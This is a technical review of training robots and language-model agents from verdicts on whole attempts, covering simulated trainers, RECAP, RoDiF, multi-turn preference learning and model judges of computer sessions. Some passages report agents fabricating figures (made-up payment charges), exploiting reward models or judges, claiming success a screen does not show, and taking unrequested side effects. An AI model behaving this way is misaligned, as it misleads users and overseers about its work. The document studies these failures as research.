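| Simulated trainer | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher true reward |
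| Stochastic | Follows the Bradley–Terry formula, so it errs mostly on close pairs |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, on easy and hard pairs alike |
| Skip | Declines to answer if neither clip earns a minimum reward |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the two rewards are close |
| Myopic | Gives each step 10% less weight than the next one |

For the myopic trainer, the first step of a 25-step clip counts only 8% as much as the last.

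Lee and colleagues tested *PEBBLE* and an updated version of the 2017 method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. *PEBBLE* did better on most of them. Both methods worked fairly well when every answer was correct, but often did poorly with the stochastic and mistake trainers. On the harder walking task, trainers who could skip or call a tie were more useful than the oracle, who had to choose every time, apparently because forcing a choice between two nearly equal clips trains the model on a difference that barely exists.

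The benchmark did not settle how to choose queries. On that walking task, *PEBBLE* learned best from pairs on which the reward models disagreed or were unsure, although more of them ended in ties. Ibarz and colleagues had found that such pairs worked no better than random ones in Atari, and the people in *CLARIFY* made more mistakes on pairs chosen by disagreement. An oracle is no more likely to make mistakes on hard pairs than on easy ones, so tests with an oracle make this way of choosing look better than it would with people.

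All six trainers read the value of a hidden reward function directly from the simulator, so they can't misjudge what happened, whereas people once approved of a simulated hand that only seemed to grasp an object. Their error rates stay the same throughout, so they neither tire nor learn. They also never change their minds about the task or try to steer the agent, as the human trainers did in Enduro and Montezuma's Revenge. In several games, that steering changed the results more than random mistakes did.

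Lee and colleagues tested one fault at a time to isolate its effect, and acknowledge that real trainers may not behave like any single one. Real trainers combine several faults, and the combinations could matter. For example, a short-sighted trainer who is also forced to choose will pick confidently between two clips based on their last few frames.

### What current methods have kept

The 2017 reward model is still in use. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) calls such a network the standard architecture and fits it to 50-step clips, with a scripted trainer that makes mistakes modelled on those in *B-Pref*. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the pairs of clips, the summed scores and the Bradley–Terry formula, but makes the comparisons fairer by giving both clips the same start, goal and obstacles. It also has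 trainers label the reasons for their choice. The reward model must then predict the reasons as well as the verdict, which provides more information when many sets of step scores fit the verdicts equally well.

In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) address that ambiguity. They also fit step scores whose sums predict the verdicts, but they argue that only the sums are trustworthy, because the verdicts never test a single step's score. They therefore train the policy to imitate whole clips, giving every action in a clip the same weight, which grows exponentially with the clip's total score. At one setting, a clip that scores 2 counts about 7.4 times as much as a clip that scores 0.

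With 500 simulated verdicts per task, this policy succeeded in 78% of attempts on average over ten robot-arm tasks, compared with 63% to 67% for policies trained on the individual step scores. The step-by-step version got much worse as clips grew from one step to about 16, while PAWS stayed fairly steady. Ten people also gave 50 verdicts each on two of the tasks. PAWS opened a door in 82% to 86% of attempts, compared with 77% for the best of the other methods, but its lead in pressing a button was too small to mean much.

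The recorded clips suited the method because they came from four policies of different skill, so most were good or bad throughout. Taranovic and colleagues expect the method to do less well on clips that mix good and bad actions, because it gives every action in a clip the same weight.

Their program also learns from a fixed set of recorded clips and verdicts, without the new rounds of verdicts that stopped the Atari agents from exploiting their reward models. It reduces the risk of such exploitation by keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour, but this also limits how far the agent can improve on that behaviour.

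These experiments rarely use human trainers. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) uses 500 to 1,000 synthetic pairs per task, with clips of 4 or 64 steps. According to *MAPL* (2026), other recent methods for robots replace human trainers with language models that compare written records of behaviour, or vision-language models that compare images.

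## Physical robots: success and failure marks on whole attempts

Anyone can check whether a robot has folded a shirt, but it is rarely possible to tell from two seconds of video whether it will finish. Some researchers working on household and factory tasks have therefore returned to judging whole attempts. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method used to train two-armed robots to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes, with one success or failure mark per attempt. The researchers work at Physical Intelligence, which builds general-purpose models for controlling robots.

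The robots' policy is a *vision-language-action model*, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. It had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many tasks, then from demonstrations of the task at hand. According to *π*0.6* (2025), Physical Intelligence's account of its own work, demonstrations easily produce a robot that succeeds half the time, but not one that succeeds every time. A small mistake puts the robot in a situation the demonstrations did not cover, where it is likely to make a bigger mistake. Still, the robots succeeded often enough to learn something from success marks.

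### From one mark to a label for every action

One round of RECAP goes as follows:

1. The robot attempts the task several hundred times. During some attempts, an expert watches and takes over by remote control to correct mistakes.
2. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. The program gives every step a reward of −1, except the last, which gets 0 after a success and a large penalty after a failure.
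4. A second network, the *value function*, learns to predict the total reward still to come from any moment of an attempt.
5. The program labels each action "positive" or "negative" by comparing what followed with the prediction.
6. The policy learns to imitate all the recorded actions, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. When the robot works, the label is always "positive".

The rewards of a successful attempt add up to minus the number of steps it took, so the value function predicts a mixture of time left and risk of failure. An action's *advantage* is the amount by which events beat that prediction over the next 50 steps, about one second:

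advantage = rewards during the second + value at its end − value at its start

Suppose an espresso robot is about to pick up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee. From this point, 10% of attempts fail and the rest take another 60 seconds. If a failure counts as 200 seconds, the expected cost is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 200 = 74 seconds, so the value is −74. The next second could go three ways:

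| What the robot does | Risk of failure afterwards | Seconds left if it succeeds | New value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grips the handle straight | 5% | 58 | −65.1 | +7.9 |
| Hesitates | 10% | 60 | −74 | −1 |
| Grips the handle at an angle | 50% | 59 | −129.5 | −56.5 |

The estimated value drops most at the crooked grip, even if nothing visibly goes wrong until the robot tries to fit the portafilter into the machine 20 seconds later. By then the value is already low, so the struggle at the machine lowers it only a little further, and a recovery has a large positive advantage. The value function learns this from hundreds of attempts, in which those with crooked grips fail more often than those with straight ones.

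Data with a positive advantage can still get a negative label, because the advantage has to exceed a threshold. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's own attempts counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, which the robot already folded reliably but slowly, they counted only the top 10% as positive.

How the policy uses the labels also matters. The researchers tried two other training methods on the same recorded data for T-shirts and shorts, and both had far lower throughput than RECAP. One imitates each action with a weight that grows with the action's advantage, so it largely ignores poor actions. The robot trained this way succeeded reasonably often but was much slower. The other method, a version of the PPO algorithm, was stable only when each update was very small, and it performed poorly.

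### A learned prediction as the reference

In APRIL, a person compared each new episode with the best one so far, while exoskeleton wearers compared each walk with the previous one. In RECAP, the program compares what happened with what usually happens from the same situation.

This also accounts for differences in how attempts start. A badly crumpled shirt lowers the prediction from the first second, so the robot's actions are not penalized for it. The reference also changes as the robot improves, because the program refits the value function after every round. However, it lags behind the robot's current ability because the data still include the demonstrations and the robot's older, weaker attempts.

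The value function can also overfit. If it memorises how individual attempts ended, it predicts the correct outcome from the first frame, and its prediction doesn't change when the robot makes a mistake. Every action then has an advantage of zero because it does exactly as well as predicted. To prevent this, Amin and colleagues mixed images and text from the web into the value function's training data.

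Other groups have run into the problem. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a study of a chess-playing robot, a large value function memorised its training attempts and did no better than chance on new ones. The researchers switched to a smaller one, but RECAP still did not help. Its variants, including one that labelled every frame of a success positive and every frame of a failure negative, succeeded 29% to 32% of the time, compared with 32% for plain imitation and 34% for imitation of filtered attempts. *SimPT* (2026) attributes part of the trouble to fitting the value function to the same attempts that it then labels. A refinement to address this raised success in simulation from 76.5% to 79.4%, over 1,400 trials for each version.

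### Laundry, espresso and boxes

Amin and colleagues measured success rate and *throughput*, the number of successful attempts per hour. The table compares the final robots with robots running the same model trained only on demonstrations.

| Task | Time limit | Attempts collected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 s | 300 in each of two rounds, without corrections | Throughput up 50%, success above 90% |
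| Fold varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 s | 450 alone, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s | 414 alone, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved, success above 90% |
| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 s | 600 alone and 360 with corrections, in each of two rounds | Throughput fell after one round, then about doubled; about 90% success at folding and labelling |

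The robots also ran for long stretches. One made espresso for 13 hours, another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours, and a third assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory.

Each task needed between 600 and 1,920 marks, roughly the number of verdicts people gave on clips in the 2017 robot experiments, but those clips took a few seconds each to judge. If every attempt ran to the time limit, the 843 espresso attempts would take 47 hours of robot time and the 1,920 box attempts would take 320 hours. A person can check a folded shirt at the end, but has to watch the espresso attempts more closely because a dropped portafilter or spilled coffee counts as a failure.

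Training also takes a lot of computing. In the conference version of the work, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) put it at about 200 hours per round on an H100, a high-end AI chip. For single delicate movements, Physical Intelligence has since developed a method called RL tokens, which learns from minutes or hours of practice without retraining the whole model.

### How much of the gain came from the marks?

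The robots learned from marks, from corrections and from the clock, and the experiments only partly separate them.

RECAP labels every action an expert takes during a correction "positive", whatever the value function predicts. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots, and *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which trained humanoids for shops, kept this rule when they used RECAP. The rule depends on experts correcting well, though Amin and colleagues acknowledge that taking over disrupts an attempt and that operators do not always act optimally. Corrections also become harder to give as the robot improves. The researchers did without corrections on T-shirts and shorts because the robot was already close to the expert's own speed.

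That makes T-shirts and shorts the cleanest test of learning without corrections. Throughput rose by half, but the success rate was already close to its maximum before the first round, so most of the gain was in speed. A person's mark doesn't measure speed, except that an attempt must finish within the time limit. The robot got faster mainly because of the −1 for every step, which is a small written reward function. The marks kept it from folding badly in order to go faster.

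A stricter version of the task tested whether marks could remove a particular fault. The robot had to fold one orange T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up, from a starting position where it often got the collar wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues describe this as learning without corrections, but their 2025 appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same experiment. The result shows that RECAP can remove a specific fault, but it is unclear whether the marks alone did so.

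In 2026 the researchers also trained a robot only on demonstrations and corrections, without the attempts it had made by itself. It did worse on T-shirts and shorts than a robot trained with the full method. This suggests that robots learn something from practice that they don't learn from corrections. It is puzzling, though, that the comparison includes corrections for a task on which the main experiment used none.

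No results are reported for training without corrections on the espresso, varied laundry or box tasks, where the gains were largest. Amin and colleagues say that the relative value of corrections and practice depends on the task, and that using both generally works best. *SimPT* also relied heavily on corrections to train a physical robot to plug in a network cable. Of the 1,672 training attempts, 802 included human help, 670 were the robot's own, and 200 were demonstrations.

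### RoDiF: comparing two attempts step by step

A trainer can also compare two full attempts, and the program then adjusts the policy directly, without a value function or reward model. *RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) does this for *diffusion policies*, which produce a movement by starting from random noise and removing the noise in stages. It adapts Direct Preference Optimization, a method from language models that makes preferred outputs more likely and rejected ones less likely.

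Their derivation begins with two actions in the same situation, of which a person prefers one. Vatsa and colleagues ask people about whole attempts instead, and assume that each action in the preferred attempt is probably better than the action at the same step of the other. One verdict on two attempts of T steps then becomes T comparisons, with the total penalty

−log σ(d₁) − log σ(d₂) − … − log σ(d_T)

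where σ is the logistic function. Each d measures how much more the training has raised the log-probability of the preferred attempt's action than that of the other attempt's action at the same step.

Suppose a trainer compares two ten-second attempts at folding a shirt and prefers attempt A to attempt B. In attempt A, the robot fumbles for four seconds, then recovers and folds neatly for the remaining six. In attempt B, it folds neatly for five seconds, then drags the shirt off the table and spends the last five failing to pick it up.

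| Seconds | Attempt A | Attempt B | Is A's action better, as RoDiF assumes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Fumbles | Folds neatly | No |
| 5 | Folds neatly | Folds neatly | No clear difference |
| 6–10 | Folds neatly | Loses the shirt | Yes |

The verdict is correct, but training on it also reinforces the fumbling, which takes up four of the ten seconds. At the start of training every d is 0, so the program reinforces the fumbling as strongly as the folding. RECAP would have an advantage here, because a good value function would give the fumbling a low value and credit both the recovery and B's opening, even though B failed.

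*Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (Luu, Ton and colleagues, 2026) makes a milder assumption by adding up the steps before comparing the attempts. Its penalty depends only on the difference between the two totals. It also starts by making the fumbling more likely, but that push fades once A's total is far enough ahead, and the six good seconds can provide most of that lead. In RoDiF, the push on each step fades only when that step's own comparison is correct.

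The matching steps also show different situations. In the sixth second, A's shirt is on the table and B's is on the floor, so comparing the two actions partly compares the situations the robot was already in. In the original derivation, the effect of the situation cancels out because both actions start from the same one, but it no longer cancels once the attempts diverge.

RoDiF includes a safeguard against wrong verdicts. It uses each comparison to rule out some policies, but does so cautiously, so that a few contradictory answers do not rule out the right one. Vatsa and colleagues report strong performance even with 30% of the verdicts corrupted. The same caution may help with false comparisons inside a correct verdict, as long as fumbling appears mostly in attempts that lose. It would not help if most attempts that start badly recover.

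### Care, smoothness and near misses

Success marks avoid RoDiF's assumption but discard much of what the person saw. When Amin and colleagues measured success rates, annotators checked several things about each attempt, such as the quality of the fold or whether a box was damaged, and the researchers combined the answers into one mark. A slightly crooked fold and a shirt on the floor can therefore both count as failures.

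A time penalty can even give the worse of two successes a higher return. If one robot makes espresso carefully in 120 seconds, and another does it in 90 but almost drops the portafilter, the careful robot gets −120 and the careless one gets −90.

The value function can recover some of this. If a loose grip often leads to a dropped portafilter in other attempts, the value function's prediction falls when the grip loosens, and that action gets a negative label even in an attempt that succeeds. But this works only for faults that sometimes cause failures or delays. If jerky movements wear out the machine or alarm people nearby but never spoil the coffee, training does nothing to discourage them.

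A trainer could mark such attempts as failures, as the researchers did with the collar, but the program would then treat a jerky success as no better than spilled coffee. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that robot evaluations report other measures alongside success rates, such as precision, recovery from failures, human interventions and safety incidents. Training could use some of the same measurements.

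Physical Intelligence has since moved towards richer descriptions of each attempt. Its *π0.7* (2026) presents one general model that learned partly from attempts recorded during RECAP training, with notes on how fast and how well the robot performed. The notes let the model learn from poor attempts without copying them, because an operator can ask for high speed and quality. The model matched the success rates of the separate RECAP models on laundry, espresso and boxes, and sometimes worked faster.

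*ValueFormer* (2026) changes the value function instead. It measures progress by the stage of the task rather than by time left, so a careful attempt need not score badly for being slow. It also keeps the size of each advantage, whereas RECAP keeps only whether it is positive or negative. During an attempt, it can warn an operator when progress drops.

### Marks from models that watch the video

RECAP still depends on people to mark attempts, correct mistakes and put the objects back for the next try. Model judges already do much of the marking for software agents, but a physical robot's attempt leaves no file or web page to inspect, so a model has to judge it from camera images.

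The last image of an attempt often doesn't show whether the robot succeeded. For example, a robot told to put a cup in the sink, turn the water on and off, and pick the cup up again should end up holding the cup, but it could also be holding the cup without having gone near the tap. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Action- and Language-Conditioned Video Assessment for Embodied Control*, therefore use a vision-language model to assess the whole attempt. The model first describes what changed from frame to frame, given the commands the robot carried out. It then uses this description to score the attempt from 0, for no progress, to 3, for a completed task. The score becomes the reward for the last step, and all earlier steps get zero.

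In simulated households, this judge almost never made the error of accepting a failed attempt, which an agent could learn to exploit. Agents trained on its scores did better than those trained on scores from single images or simpler video comparisons, but worse than agents that received the simulator's true results. The tests did not include physical robots, where poor lighting or an arm in front of the camera could hide the moment that shows whether the attempt succeeded.

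A learned simulator could predict the result of an attempt without running the robot. *Physical AI* warns that a policy may exploit the simulator's errors, making its results look better than they are, and says that these predictions cannot replace measuring what physically happened.

Luu and colleagues use a program that compares images from each attempt with a few expert demonstrations and estimates how much of the demonstrated sequence the robot has completed, in the right order. Given two clips, it ranks the one with more progress higher. A clip that takes the robot from 30% to 50% of the task beats one that goes from 70% to 75%, even though the second ends nearer the goal. They avoid using a large model as the judge because, they argue, such models need a lot of computing and may produce false details or handle unfamiliar tasks badly.

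This produces comparisons without a human trainer, and in simulated tasks it worked better than further imitation. The program scores each clip against several demonstrations and keeps the best score, which allows for different ways of doing a task. But if a robot found a good way to fold a shirt that none of the experts had used, it would probably still get a low score.

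## Language-model agents: verdicts on whole conversations and computer sessions

A language-model agent leaves a fuller record than a robot does, because a trainer can read every word of a chatbot's conversation and every click and keystroke of an agent that operates a computer. But in most preference training of language models, the trainer judges single replies, reading a prompt and two possible answers and picking the better one. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on comparisons of complete conversations instead.

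### What single replies leave out

A reply that looks bad by itself can be part of a good conversation. A very high opening price can lead to a better sale, even if it seems like a mistake when the seller names it. A chatbot that asks for more details could end up giving a much better answer than one that answers at once, though its first reply may seem less helpful. A trainer who sees only those two first replies has to guess what the user would have said next, just as a trainer who compares single robot actions has to guess how the walk will end.

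In Lang and colleagues' method, the agent holds two conversations that start from the same prompt, and one verdict records which was better. The program then works out what each reply contributed:

value of a reply = average chance that the finished conversation wins − penalty for drifting from the original model

The average covers the different ways the user and the agent might continue. The opposing conversation runs from the beginning, so it may never reach the same point. Suppose a teaching agent can either explain fractions straight away or first ask what the student already knows. If conversations that continue from the explanation win 45% of the time and those that continue from the question win 70%, the question is worth 0.25 more, leaving out the penalty, even though nobody judged the question itself separately.

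This method does not need the Bradley–Terry model, which implies that a trainer who tends to prefer conversation A to B and B to C also tends to prefer A to C. Real preferences can be circular, for example if one conversation is clearer, another shorter and a third friendlier. Lang and colleagues therefore look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which game theorists call a *Nash equilibrium*. They prove that their algorithm finds one when the program can keep a separate entry for every possible state of the conversation.

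Despite the paper's title, its main experiment did not test human trainers. Google's Gemini model produced conversations between a teacher and a student, and the preferences followed a *constitution*, a written description of effective learning. This technique comes from research in which a language model applies the rules instead of a person. Training on whole conversations clearly beat training reply by reply. In a second test, the agent sold cars, and the sale price served as a known reward. An agent trained only on comparisons did about as well as one given the price. Both results support the algorithm, but they provide little evidence about how reliably people can compare long conversations.

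*Regressing the Relative Future* (2025) describes another problem with training on stored conversations, called covariate shift. The earlier turns usually come from a policy other than the one being trained, so an agent can learn to respond well in those conversations and still do badly in its own. Robots trained on demonstrations have the same problem.

### Reading a computer session

A *computer-use agent* carries out instructions on a computer or phone by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. Its trajectory usually contains a screenshot, written reasoning and an action for each step. A long task can take 100 steps.

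The last screenshot may not show that something went wrong. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to look up subscription payments in one application and use them in a memo and a post. At step 14, it skipped seven real automatic payments and made up charges instead. The false figures went into the saved memo and, 50 steps later, into the draft post. A trainer would have to check the payment records to notice the error. Across the 619 failed attempts in the study, errors stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps.

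Reading such records carefully is slow. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that it took an average of about 20 minutes for an attempt from τ-bench, where an agent handles customer-service requests, and 30 minutes for one from DA-Code, where an agent analyses data by writing programs. Twenty minutes is about 300 times as long as contractors took to compare two clips in 2017.

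Those times are also for an easier job than judging an attempt from scratch. A model had already flagged steps as wrong, and one of three professional data scientists decided whether each flagged error was real and the model's explanation correct. They did not look for errors the model had missed, because that would have taken much longer.

Pisupati and colleagues cite a figure of about two hours for annotating an attempt at a SWE-bench software-repair task that takes an experienced engineer about one hour. Marking only whether the attempt succeeded would probably be faster, but verdicts are much less appealing if judging an attempt takes longer than doing the task.

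*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how much human time it took to produce a large set of success marks. Three graduate students independently read each of 1,128 attempts on websites, phones and desktop computers. Two senior reviewers discussed the attempts on which the students disagreed, and the team rechecked many of the hardest ones. The work took roughly 800 hours and left 1,019 usable attempts, or about 47 minutes of human time for each. Even if the students' first readings had taken all 800 hours, they would have averaged about 14 minutes each.

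### How far readers agree

In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked nine graduate students whether phone agents had completed their tasks. Two students judging the same attempt agreed 88.4% of the time. The other studies measured agreement in different ways and on different questions.

| Study | What people assessed | Readers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
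| Wang and colleagues | Success or failure of 931 attempts on phones | Two to four per attempt | 88.4% between pairs of readers |
| Sun and colleagues | Success or failure of 1,128 attempts on computers and phones | Three per attempt | 83.3% between pairs, alpha 0.797 |
| Pisupati and colleagues | Errors flagged by a model in 15 attempts | Three per attempt | Alpha 0.78 |
| Hu and colleagues (2026) | Causes of failure in 619 long workflows | A team of ten | Up to 98.6%, kappa 0.77 to 0.88 |

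*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that two readers would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the phone study, 52.8% of the attempts were successes. Two readers who marked attempts at random in that proportion would agree 0.528² + 0.472² ≈ 50% of the time, so the observed agreement of 88.4% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.77. If 90% of the attempts had been successes, random marks would agree 82% of the time, and the same 88.4% would give a kappa of 0.36.

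*Krippendorff's alpha* applies the same idea to any number of readers. Sun and colleagues call their alpha "calibrated", and the calibration must affect the value a good deal. With two possible marks, chance agreement is at least 50%, so 83.3% agreement would ordinarily give an alpha of no more than 0.67. The kappa values in the workflow study are not directly comparable either, because those readers were looking for the decisive error in attempts that had failed.

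Clear criteria remove one source of disagreement. If an agent correctly reports a shop's opening hours without looking them up, one reader might pass it because the answer is right, and another might fail it for guessing. *OSReward* counts an answer as a failure if the agent did not obtain or check it on the computer, so both readers should fail this agent. The team also rejected nearly half of about 1,500 draft instructions, partly for being ambiguous. The workflow study gave each task a fixed list of yes-or-no criteria, and the agent had to meet all of them.

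The studies differ too much to show how much such rules increase agreement. A reader who follows the rules can still miss an error, such as a wrong number on screen 14. When senior reviewers rechecked 373 difficult attempts from *OSReward*, they found that 18 still had the wrong mark.

### From 296 human marks to an automatic reward

Sun and colleagues calculate that a modest training run of 200 updates needs 51,200 verdicts. At 14 minutes each, these would take one person about 12,000 hours, or six years of full-time work. Researchers therefore use a small number of human verdicts to check or train a model judge, which then supplies the reward.

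Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026), in *Darwin Mobile Agent*, trained a phone agent this way:

1. People read 296 recorded attempts, 147 at English tasks and 149 at Chinese ones, and marked each as a success or failure.
2. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the same attempts with nine different combinations of instructions and evidence.
3. They compared the model's verdicts with the human marks. The best combinations were right 90% of the time in English and 89% in Chinese.
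4. The agent practised eight tasks, such as setting an alarm for 9 a.m. on weekdays, on phones hosted in a data centre. The judge's verdicts supplied the reward.
5. The program used a value function to divide the credit among the agent's actions, much as in RECAP.

The researchers used the human verdicts to choose the judge's instructions, but not to train the judge or the agent. The verdicts also showed that the judge needed to see the whole attempt. On the English tasks, its accuracy was 76% with only the final state, 85% with all the screenshots and actions, and 90% when a marker also showed where the agent had tapped. The 90% is probably slightly too high, because the researchers picked the best of nine versions using the same attempts they used to measure accuracy.

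A judge that is 90% accurate can still produce a poor reward. The published figures imply that the judge passed roughly one in ten of the failed English attempts. Suppose an agent succeeds in only 10 of 100 attempts. The judge passes 9 of the successes and about 9 of the 90 failures, so half of the rewards go to failed attempts. If the agent succeeded half the time, only about a tenth of the rewards would be wrong. Beechey and colleagues chose tasks the agent could already sometimes complete so that it would have something to learn from, which also made the judge's passes more trustworthy.

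The agent's success rate rose during training. But the reported improvement is apparently based on the same judge's verdicts, so it cannot show whether the agent got better at the tasks or at satisfying the judge.

### Comparing attempts within a group

Gu, Ai and colleagues (2025), in *Mobile-R1*, had GPT-4o score whole attempts from 0 to 4 and divided the scores by four. The agent tried each task four times, and the program compared each attempt with the group:

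advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

For example, scores of 1, 1, 2 and 4 become rewards of 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Their average is 0.5, and the advantages are about −0.8, −0.8, 0 and 1.6. (This leaves out a smaller reward for correctly formatted output.) Each attempt is compared with the agent's average on the same task, so a judge that is too generous by the same amount every time doesn't change the advantages. However, every step in an attempt gets the same advantage, including the mistakes in the best attempt.

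To check GPT-4o as a judge, three people scored 30 attempts without seeing its scores. Their majority score matched GPT-4o's in 21 cases and differed by one level in the other nine. The weighted kappa, which penalises a one-level difference much less than a four-level one, was 0.92. This suggests that GPT-4o puts attempts in roughly the right order, but these attempts were spread evenly across the five levels. Four attempts by one agent at one task may be much more alike and harder to rank.

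The judge's scores added little to the final result. Before training on whole attempts, the agent had learned from people's records of the correct action at each step and completed 29.4% of the 500 test tasks without a mistake. Training on whole attempts raised this to 30.6%, or six more tasks. When the researchers skipped an earlier stage that rewarded individual actions, the reward from whole attempts stopped improving. When an agent almost never succeeds, its attempts differ little in ways the judge can reward.

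Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether the judge's accuracy matters. They trained the same phone agent with four sources of reward, and a programmed checker scored the results.

| Source of reward | Agreement with human marks | Best success rate of the trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed checker | 94.6% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% |
| Qwen | 88.8% | 39.9% |

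Agents trained with more accurate rewards performed better, though the first agent had an advantage because it was trained on the same checker that tested it. GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate but made different mistakes. Of the attempts GPT-5.2 passed, 93.7% had succeeded, compared with 80.2% for Qwen. This may explain the small difference between the agents trained on their verdicts, since a wrong pass directly rewards a failure, but the evidence is weak because the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training.

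### Credit for failed attempts

Sun and colleagues built *OSReward* to test how reliable such judges are. They gave 27 models the instruction, the last five screenshots, and the full text of the agent's reasoning and actions. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, agreed with the human verdicts most often, on 89.7% of attempts. On 284 especially hard attempts, it agreed 69.7% of the time, and the average judge 52%. About 70% of the hard attempts were failures, so a judge that marked every attempt a failure would have done about as well as the best model. Human readers had initially disagreed on most of these attempts, so a person judging alone would have struggled too.

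The models wrongly passed attempts more often than they wrongly failed them, by three to one across all judges and by about two to one among the strongest. Two-thirds of all errors were passes given to attempts that had stopped short of the goal.

The main reason seems to be that the judges relied on the agent's account of what it did. Removing the text of its reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on average and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. Showing three screenshots instead of five changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. If an agent confidently says it has booked a flight, the judge tends to accept the claim even when the screen shows no booking.

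Judges can be too strict as well as too lenient. Wang and colleagues looked at attempts that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With Qwen as the judge, 71 of 78 such attempts were failures marked as successes. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of 48 were successes marked as failures, often because the model relied too heavily on the last screenshot and missed a task that the agent had completed earlier. On phone tasks, their most accurate judge was right 90.9% of the time, using 48 screenshots and the list of actions but none of the agent's reasoning.

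In *OSReward*, a majority vote among the three best judges was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. At least one judge gave the right verdict for 99% of the attempts, but a vote could not identify which judge was right. Longer reasoning hardly helped the strongest models. Running the same judge again with some randomness changed 6% to 9% of its verdicts, which is a serious flaw when each verdict serves as a reward.

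Training a judge helped more. Sun and colleagues collected about 97,000 training examples from attempts that several strong models judged the same way, then trained a small open model to reproduce their reasoning and verdicts, with extra training on failures that looked like successes. The share of hard failures it identified rose from 14.1% to 57.6%, but the share of hard successes it identified fell from 97.7% to 66.3%. They estimate that the 51,200 verdicts for a training run would cost about $68 with this judge, compared with $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8.

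No person marked the training examples, so if all the strong models made the same mistake about an attempt, their wrong verdict could enter the collection as correct. The 1,019 human-marked attempts, which the researchers kept out of training, provide a check on this.

Improving a judge's written instructions takes fewer resources than training the judge. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) had a program repeatedly revise a judge's criteria until its verdicts better matched known results. On τ-bench, the share of failed attempts that the judge passed fell from 17.3% to 11.5%. The difference was only three attempts, and the known results came from automatic checks, not people.

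Human feedback on a judge's explanations could supply more detail than a success mark. In *Counsel*, people agreed with the strongest judge about where an error occurred for roughly 88% of its flags, but accepted its explanation for only about 65%. Those labels could help train a judge to explain errors better. But people reviewed only what the judges flagged, so the labels reveal false alarms but not missed errors, which were the bigger problem in *OSReward*.

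### What people still judge

In these studies, people write or approve many of the tasks, set the rules for success, and mark between 30 and about 1,000 attempts to check a judge. They are mostly graduate students and professional annotators who follow written criteria. A user who gives an agent a real errand might also care about things the instruction does not mention.

A plain success mark would reward an attempt with side effects as much as a clean one. Sun and colleagues had people rate how closely the agent kept to the task in 439 successful attempts. In 59 of them, the agent did something minor that nobody had asked for, such as briefly putting an item in a shopping cart. The researchers removed one further attempt in which the agent completed the task but also did something with a lasting effect on the user.

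Model judges were poor at telling clean attempts from those with side effects. Averaged over the two groups, the best model gave the right rating 58.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most models gave nearly every attempt the top rating. For now, a person who reads the whole record is much better at this kind of verdict.

Beechey and colleagues argue that using a fixed model as the outside judge limits how far an agent can improve, and propose that the agent should eventually learn to verify its own work instead. Its understanding of success could then improve along with its abilities, but its mistakes about what counts as success could also grow. Quinn and colleagues cite earlier findings that self-correction can fail, or make results worse, when a model relies only on its own judgement.

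## How much an agent can learn from one verdict per episode

A reader who spends 20 minutes reviewing a computer session and marks it a success has answered one yes-or-no question. In information theory, such an answer carries at most one bit, the amount it carries when both answers were equally likely beforehand.

### Bits per verdict and per hour

If the program expects a "yes" with probability p, the answer carries on average

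h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 when p is 0.5, 0.47 when it is 0.9 and 0.08 when it is 0.99. An agent that fails 99 attempts in 100 therefore learns very little from a typical success mark. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) applies the same limit to language models that get a right-or-wrong reward for solving word problems. If a model tries a problem k times, the rewards carry at most k bits, however long its answers are.

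Errors lower the figure further. If one verdict in ten is wrong at random, each verdict carries at most 1 − h(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits, so about 19 of them are needed to convey as much as ten correct ones.

The time each verdict takes matters far more. Contractors who judged two-second clips in 2017 took about four seconds per answer, while careful readers of agent sessions took about 20 minutes.

| | Short clips | Computer sessions |
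|---|---|---|
| Verdicts per hour | 900 | 3 |
| Most bits per hour, no errors | 900 | 3 |
| Most bits per hour, one in ten wrong | 478 | 1.6 |

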